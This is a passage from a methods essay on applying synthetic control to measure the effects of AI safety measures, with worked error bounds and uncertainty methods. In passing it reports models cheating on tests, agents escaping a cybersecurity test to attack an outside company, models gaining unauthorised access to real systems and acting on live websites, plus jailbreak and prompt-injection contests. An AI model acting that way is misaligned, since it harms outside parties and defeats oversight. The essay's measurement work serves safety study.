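A larger donor pool is not always better, as Lee, Lim and colleagues note in *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (2026). Grok is a doubtful donor for Fable even at a weight of 7 percent, because a model that cheats in half its runs may react very differently to a new kind of task. A blend that is good for one outcome may also be bad for another. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads.

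### Whether rival models change together

A useful rival donor would face the same attacks as the treated model but not introduce the same safeguards. There is some evidence that different models face the same attacks. In a public contest that Gray Swan held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made about 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of more than 20 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3 percent for the hardest model to break to 11.4 percent for the easiest. The contest paid people to attack many models, so it does not show how quickly a jailbreak spreads among ordinary users. But the results suggest that equal exposure can have very unequal effects, so a rival must also match the treated model's sensitivity to attacks.

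Rivals may also have reasons to change their safeguards at the same time. In July 2026, Faisal reports, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Whether or not either company copied the other's safeguards, both had a reason to tighten their testing that summer, so neither would have been a safe donor for a study of the other's new restrictions.

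Release dates can also coincide. Gray Swan lists Astra and Sol under 17 November and Neon under 18 November. If Google had introduced a safety measure with Neon, an analyst using OpenAI's fleet as the donor would have compared two new models. Their training and other safeguards would also have differed, so the comparison would not have isolated the effect of Google's measure.

Shared training data is another possible link between models, because their developers draw on much of the same public web. This matters for synthetic control if it makes the models' rates change at the same time. But two models could have learned the same harmful behavior from that data and still respond differently to a new jailbreak.

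Even the ranking of rival models depends on how they are tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also tested how often models cheat, and treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on those tests from July, gives rates between 11.4 and 14.1 percent for three OpenAI models, and 9.1 and 7.8 percent for two Anthropic models. In Gray Swan's later tests, OpenAI's best models cheated less than Anthropic's. The two sets of tests used different models and tasks, so their results do not contradict each other. But an analyst who took one company's rates from one set and its rival's from the other could mistake a difference between tests for the effect of a safety measure.

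When only a few rival developers can serve as donors, one company's decision can change the whole comparison. Wang, Xing and Ye (2025), in *A L-Infinity Norm Counterfactual and Synthetic Control Approach*, warn against relying on a few heavily weighted donors when shocks are frequent. Spreading the weights more evenly made little difference to their estimate for the California tobacco law, but gave a much larger estimated effect for a regulation of the US stock market. AI models are probably closer to the stock market in how often shocks occur. But spreading the weights does not help if most of the available models are poor matches or introduce similar safeguards.

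### Three safety events from 2026

Three events at Anthropic show how the conditions can fail. For each event, the table lists an outcome an analyst could try to measure, possible sources of donors, and the condition most at risk.

| Event | Outcome | Candidate donors | Condition most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5's safeguards, from June | Harmful cybersecurity answers per 10,000 requests | Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8, rival models | A match before the measure starts |
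| Withdrawal of two models, 12 June to 1 July | Harmful cybersecurity answers per week from all of a developer's models | Rival developers | No effect on donors |
| Suspension of live internet access in internal evaluations, October | Unintended actions on outside systems per 1,000 evaluation runs | Rival developers' evaluations, Claude's internal use outside evaluations | Donors stay untreated |

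Fable 5 launched with safeguards, so it has no pre-period of public use to which an analyst could fit weights. When the safeguards flag a request on certain topics, such as building malware, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The measure also changed almost immediately. Fortune (2026) reports that, after a backlash that began within hours of the release, Anthropic reversed a policy that had covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research.

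Mythos 5 is the closest donor technically, but Anthropic chose its users because they defend computer systems, so their requests probably differ from those of the public. The problem with Opus 4.8 is that it receives the flagged requests. According to Constellation Research, the conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back.

Even a small share of Fable's sessions could change Opus's figures considerably. Suppose Opus handles 960,000 sessions of its own each week, and 10 in every 10,000 include a harmful request. If Fable sends it another 40,000 flagged sessions, and 5 percent of those include a harmful request, the rate across all Opus sessions would rise from 10 to about 30 per 10,000. Anthropic could leave out the switched conversations, because it labels each response with the model that answered. It would be harder to identify people who started a new conversation with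 Opus after a block.

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article on model licensing. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A withdrawn model gives no answers, so its rate of harmful answers cannot be the outcome. An analyst could instead count harmful answers from all of Anthropic's models, divide each developer's count by its average before the withdrawal, and compare Anthropic's change with that of its rivals. These counts would go back further than the withdrawn models do, and would correctly include users who moved to another Claude model.

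Users who moved to a rival would still be a problem, because their harmful requests would raise the donors' counts and make the withdrawal look more effective than it was. Italians who lost ChatGPT could still reach it through a VPN, but users of the withdrawn models had to find another product. The return of the models offers a partial check. If rivals' counts rose in June and fell again in July, displacement would be a plausible explanation. But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and the analyst would need several competing companies to grade their private logs the same way.

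In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken the unintended actions on real websites described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. None of those evaluations could therefore be a donor. Claude's ordinary internal use might still involve the internet, but the tasks people give it at work differ from those in a test designed to find dangerous abilities. Rival developers' evaluations would be more similar, but the July incidents had given those companies reasons to add restrictions too.

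The period before the suspension is also hard to use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier classifier that detects attempts to escape a testing environment, blocks the action and ends the task. Incidents could therefore have started falling before October. After the suspension, a rate near zero would not be surprising, since a model without internet access can reach a live website only if the restriction fails. It is harder to estimate how many incidents would have happened if the evaluations had stayed online with the classifier running.

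Anthropic could learn more about this by restoring access in stages, perhaps in random order. Evaluations still offline would show what happens without access, and those back online would show how well the classifier works. Anthropic would have to run the same tasks in both groups and keep their agents from sharing records with each other.

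## Whether copies of one model count as independent observations

Suppose an operator has put its filter in 300 deployments and has valid donors for all of them. Averaging over them should give a far more precise estimate than studying one, provided their prediction errors are mostly unrelated. But all 300 run the same model, so a single jailbreak can raise the rate of harmful responses in all of them in the same week.

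### What the method assumes is independent

Synthetic control does not need independent outcomes. In the factor model, shared shocks move every deployment's rate, which is why a blend of some deployments can predict another. In the analysis of correlated weights, Moev assumes that εᵢₜ, the noise that remains after accounting for measured traits and shared shocks, is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Every deployment's noise in every week then comes from the same distribution, and knowing one value does not help predict any other. This rules out noise that two deployments share or that carries over from one week to the next.

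Moev's bound on the estimation error needs four more assumptions:

- The weights reproduce every treated unit's earlier outcomes and traits exactly. Units with the same traits share weights, so they would need identical histories. Moev considers this unlikely in practice.
- Extreme values of the noise are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer.
- The shared shocks moved separately enough in the pre-period to distinguish their effects.
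- The study covers one period after the intervention, so the bound does not apply to an average over several weeks.

### Moev's error bound

With probability at least 1 − 3e^(−h²/4), the error in the estimated average effect is smaller than

(Fλₘₐₓ²/φₘᵢₙ) × √(2σ²n₀/T₀ + hσ/(T₀√T₀)) + hσFλₘᵢₙ²/φₘₐₓ² + hσ√2.

Here σ is the size of the noise, F the number of shared shocks, n₀ the number of donors and T₀ the number of weeks in the pre-period. The largest and smallest absolute values of the shocks are λₘₐₓ and λₘᵢₙ, while φₘᵢₙ and φₘₐₓ measure how strongly the weakest and strongest combinations of shocks appeared in the pre-period. The analyst chooses h to set the confidence level, and 95 percent requires an h of about 4.05.

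| Term | Source of the error | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Noise in the donors' histories | A longer pre-period reduces it. More donors increase it, as does a shock that barely appeared before the launch. |
| Second | Noise in the treated units' histories | Moev expects it to be small, because it divides the smallest shock by the largest φ. |
| Third | Noise in the week after the launch | Only the size of the noise and the confidence level matter. |

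The bound does not depend on the number of treated units, n₁, so a larger fleet does not by itself tighten it. The bound is also very wide. With noise of 2 harmful responses per 10,000 requests, 100 donors, six weeks of history and one shared shock with a constant value of 1, its three terms are 11.6, 8.1 and 11.4, which add up to 31. Two years of history would reduce the total only to 22, still about three times the filter's effect of 7.

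The third term does not include n₁ because the treated units share donors. If donor A has an unusually bad week, every synthetic control that uses A is too high, so the errors in the estimated effects are correlated even when the noise is independent. Moev uses an inequality that holds however strongly the errors are correlated, including the worst case, in which they are all identical and averaging does not reduce them.

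The second term is looser than it needs to be. It bounds the average of n₁T₀ noise values, which are independent by assumption, so it should shrink in proportion to 1/√(n₁T₀), but the proof omits that factor.

### What averaging can achieve

A larger fleet can still improve the estimate. The table gives the standard deviation of the error in one week's average effect, calculated with the earlier formula and assuming i.i.d. noise, correct weights and σ = 2.

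| Treated deployments | Weight spread evenly over 100 donors | Weight split between two donors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.45 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 1.42 |
| 3,000 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

Going from one treated deployment to 300 reduces noise a lot, but going from 300 to 3,000 reduces it very little, because most of the remaining noise comes from the donors. More units also don't necessarily improve the individual comparisons. In Moev's simulations, the typical error in predicting a single treated unit's outcome was 1.80 whether the data contained 100, 150 or 200 units.

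### Why deployments of one model may share errors

These calculations still assume that noise is independent across deployments. But deployments of one model share its weights, so a prompt that defeats the safety training in one will probably work in others. They may also share a filter, an update schedule, servers and the classifier that counts harmful responses. A faulty update or an outage can therefore change the recorded rate of harmful responses in hundreds of deployments on the same day.

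Errors in different deployments of one model become correlated when something changes in many of them at once. Identical weights alone do not cause this, because a permanent weakness in the model raises the rate every week, and the comparison with earlier weeks accounts for it.

Even then, the estimate goes wrong only if the change affects the treated deployments more or less than their donors.

The filter can also create a shock that affects only treated deployments. If someone publishes a way around it, all 300 may lose its benefit in the same week. The estimate would correctly show a smaller effect that week, but the operator would have seen only one bypass, not 300, and would have little evidence about how often to expect another.

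### The effective number of observations

Suppose that each of n errors has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of r. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the variance of their average as (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)r]. The average is therefore as precise as one from

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent observations. With 10,000 deployments and a correlation of only 0.01, this effective number is about 99.

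| Deployments | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 231 | 75 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r. When r is 0.01, an operator needs 99 deployments to get the equivalent of 50 independent ones, 891 to get 90 and 9,801 to get 99, and can never reach 100.

The relevant r is the correlation between the errors that remain after subtracting each deployment's synthetic control. Raw rates may be much more strongly correlated, because they include the shocks that the subtraction removes.

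### Measurements of related errors

Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, mainly when several models judge other systems' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though it was still more accurate than any single judge.

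*RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, and concludes that even an unlimited panel would provide no more information than two independent judges. This is probably too pessimistic, because the correlations are between scores rather than errors, and two good judges give similar scores partly because both are right.

Models' errors are also correlated on tasks other than judging. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

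An operator cannot use any of these figures as r for its fleet. The models in these studies answered identical questions, but deployments mostly receive different requests. The studies also compared errors across questions rather than across weeks. The studies are most relevant when attackers send the same jailbreak to many deployments. If different models often fail on the same question, copies of one model probably will too.

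An operator can estimate r, the correlation between deployments' errors, from its own logs by leaving six of the earlier weeks out when fitting the weights and then predicting those weeks. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 4 for a single deployment and 0.8 for the average of 300 deployments. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.23. The effective number of deployments is (4/0.8)² = 25, which implies an r of about 0.04. But six weeks contain only six draws of any weekly shock, so the true standard deviation of the average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.

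### Shared shocks that the weights can remove

Supporters of synthetic control have a good reply to the concern about related errors. They treat outages and jailbreaks as shared shocks in the statistical model, not as noise. If a blend of donors is as sensitive to these shocks as the treated deployment, subtracting the blend removes them. Ferman's proof for large donor pools requires the noise to be independent across units, so the shared shocks must account for everything that makes units move together. If they do, the remaining r could be close to zero even though the raw rates rise and fall together.

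This works only for shocks that appeared before the launch. Ferman requires every shared shock to vary enough in the pre-period to reveal its effects. If a shock barely appeared in that period, φₘᵢₙ in Moev's bound is close to zero and the first term is very large.

Suppose the filter starts in week 20, and in week 22 a new attack hides instructions in web pages. The attack adds 10 harmful responses per 10,000 requests, but only in deployments that can browse the web. If 60 percent of the treated deployments can browse, their average rate rises by 6. If browsing deployments have only 20 percent of the weight in the synthetic control, the predicted rate rises by 2. This difference makes the filter look less effective by 4 harmful responses per 10,000 requests, and the error would be the same with 30,000 deployments as with 300.

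Matching on web access would have prevented this error, but the operator would have had to know that it mattered. Assigning the filter at random would also have helped.

### Errors that last for weeks

Noise can also persist over time. A jailbreak that circulates among one company's employees may raise that deployment's rate for a month. If each week's error correlates at 0.6 with the previous week's, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, twelve weeks give about as much information about the average effect as three and a half independent weeks.

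Moev's analysis excludes such noise, but Ferman's proof allows each unit's noise to persist if the dependence fades quickly enough. The prediction intervals that Cattaneo and colleagues proposed in 2021 also allow fading dependence. They can handle rates that drift without limit, as long as the gap between the treated unit and its synthetic control stays stable.

Drifts that belong to only one deployment are a more serious problem. A tutoring product may slowly gain teenage users while a coding assistant's customers gradually take on riskier projects. If both rates rise for a year, the coding assistant gets a large weight in the tutoring product's synthetic control, although the two trends are unrelated. Liu and Xu (2026) explain in *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* that two unrelated series that wander at random can appear closely correlated, and that these chance correlations do not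 shrink as the pre-period gets longer. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one does not prevent such matches either.

Averaging over many treated deployments cancels much of their individual drift, but not the drift of a few donors with large weights. The analyst could match week-to-week changes instead of levels, which removes many chance matches. However, this also discards slow movements that the deployments really share, which are useful for choosing donors.

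Liu and Xu's method fits a blend of donors and a smooth remainder together, then forecasts the remainder from the treated unit's own past. To decide how much to leave to the forecast, the analyst fits the model up to an early date, checks its predictions for the next few periods, then moves the date forward and repeats. Liu and Xu applied the method to Hong Kong's income per head around its 1997 return to China. It predicted held-out periods more accurately than the alternatives they tested.

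### Rare harms

Suppose a severe harm occurs once in 100,000 requests and a deployment handles 20,000 requests a week. The deployment will average 0.2 events a week and, if events are independent, will have none in 82 percent of weeks. Over six weeks, 30 percent of such deployments will have none.

A treated deployment that had six weeks with no events perfectly matches any donor that also had none, but the match carries little information. A donor with half the risk would have no events in six weeks 55 percent of the time, and one with twice the risk 9 percent of the time. A single event is not much more informative, because it raises the weekly rate from 0 to 5 per 100,000 and the fitting procedure then gives more weight to donors that also had an event that week.

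Rare events also conflict with Moev's assumptions about the noise. Larger deployments have steadier rates, so the noise does not have the same distribution across deployments. Extreme values may also be common. One persistent attacker who causes 50 events in an afternoon would raise this deployment's weekly rate to 250 per 100,000.

Pooling 300 such deployments would give an expected 60 events a week, with a standard deviation of about 8 if events are independent. That is precise enough to detect the effect of a filter that halves the harm, but not to show where the filter works best. If each attacker causes ten events, however, the 60 events come from only six attackers, and the standard deviation rises to about 24. The operator should therefore count attackers as well as events, where it can identify them.

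### Uncertainty estimates that allow for related errors

An interval that treats every deployment as independent can be far too narrow. The table compares it with four alternatives.

| Method | Errors shared by deployments | Errors that last for weeks | A new kind of shock after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample deployments one at a time | Ignores them | Allows for them if it keeps each history whole | Ignores it |
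| Resample whole clusters | Allows for them within clusters | Allows for them if it keeps each history whole | Ignores it |
| Prediction intervals | Can allow for any relationship | Allow for them if they fade | Need an assumption about its size |
| Placebo dates | Allow for them | Allow for them if the history is long enough | Ignore it |
| Placebo groups after random assignment | Allow for them | Allow for them | Allow for it |

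Resampling means drawing deployments at random from the data, with repeats, and recalculating the estimate many times. If the 300 deployments belong to 30 customers with ten each, the analyst should draw whole customers. With a correlation of 0.5 between deployments of the same customer and none between customers, the 300 provide about as much information as 55 independent deployments. Drawing them one at a time would make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be. Drawing whole customers still doesn't account for a shock that reaches every customer, and it becomes unreliable when there are few customers.

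The theory behind resampling is also incomplete for some estimators. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest resampling for their partially pooled weights but don't prove that it gives valid intervals, as Cattaneo, Feng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Synthetic Controls with Staggered Treatment Adoption*.

Cattaneo and colleagues instead use prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the effect with a chosen probability. These intervals combine two sources of uncertainty. Noise in the pre-period influences the weights, so the analyst simulates how much they could have varied. The outcomes after the launch also contain new errors, for which the analyst calculates a limit. The 2023 paper extends this approach to many treated units with different start dates, and Cattaneo, Feng and colleagues (2022) provide free software for it in *scpi*.

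For an average over treated units, the limit on the new errors depends heavily on whether those errors are independent. If each deployment's error has size σ and extreme values are rare, the average error stays within about 2.7σ with 95 percent probability, however closely the errors are related. If they are independent, the analyst can divide that limit by √n₁, where n₁ is the number of treated deployments. With σ equal to 2 and 300 deployments, the limit is ±5.4 without assuming independence and ±0.3 with it. Cattaneo and colleagues note that synthetic control studies rarely assume independence between units. With the wider limit, an operator could detect an effect of 7 but not one of 3.

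The operator can estimate σ from the pre-period, but a new kind of attack could make the errors larger. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the calculation with different values of σ. An estimated effect of −7 would be distinguishable from zero unless σ exceeded about 2.6, or somewhat less after allowing for uncertainty in the weights. The operator can then judge whether errors of that size are plausible.

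An operator that checks the effect every week also needs to account for the number of checks. If each of twelve weekly intervals has a 5 percent chance of missing the true effect, the chance that at least one misses it could be as high as 60 percent. The 2023 paper includes wider intervals that cover all the weeks together.

Placebo dates, which the study of words in podcasts also used, measure the fleet's average error directly. Each pretend launch covers the whole fleet, so the results include any errors that deployments share. But long test periods leave room for few separate tests. An operator with 104 weeks of history who uses 52 of them to fit the weights can run only four separate twelve-week tests, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/5.

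Random assignment offers the strongest protection. The analyst can then form placebo groups by repeating the original draw. Because the test relies only on that draw, related errors, persistent errors and new attacks do not invalidate it as a test of whether the filter had any effect. However, the analyst must shuffle the units that the operator randomised. If the operator drew 30 customers at random, the analyst must shuffle those 30 customers, even if they run 10,000 copies of the model.
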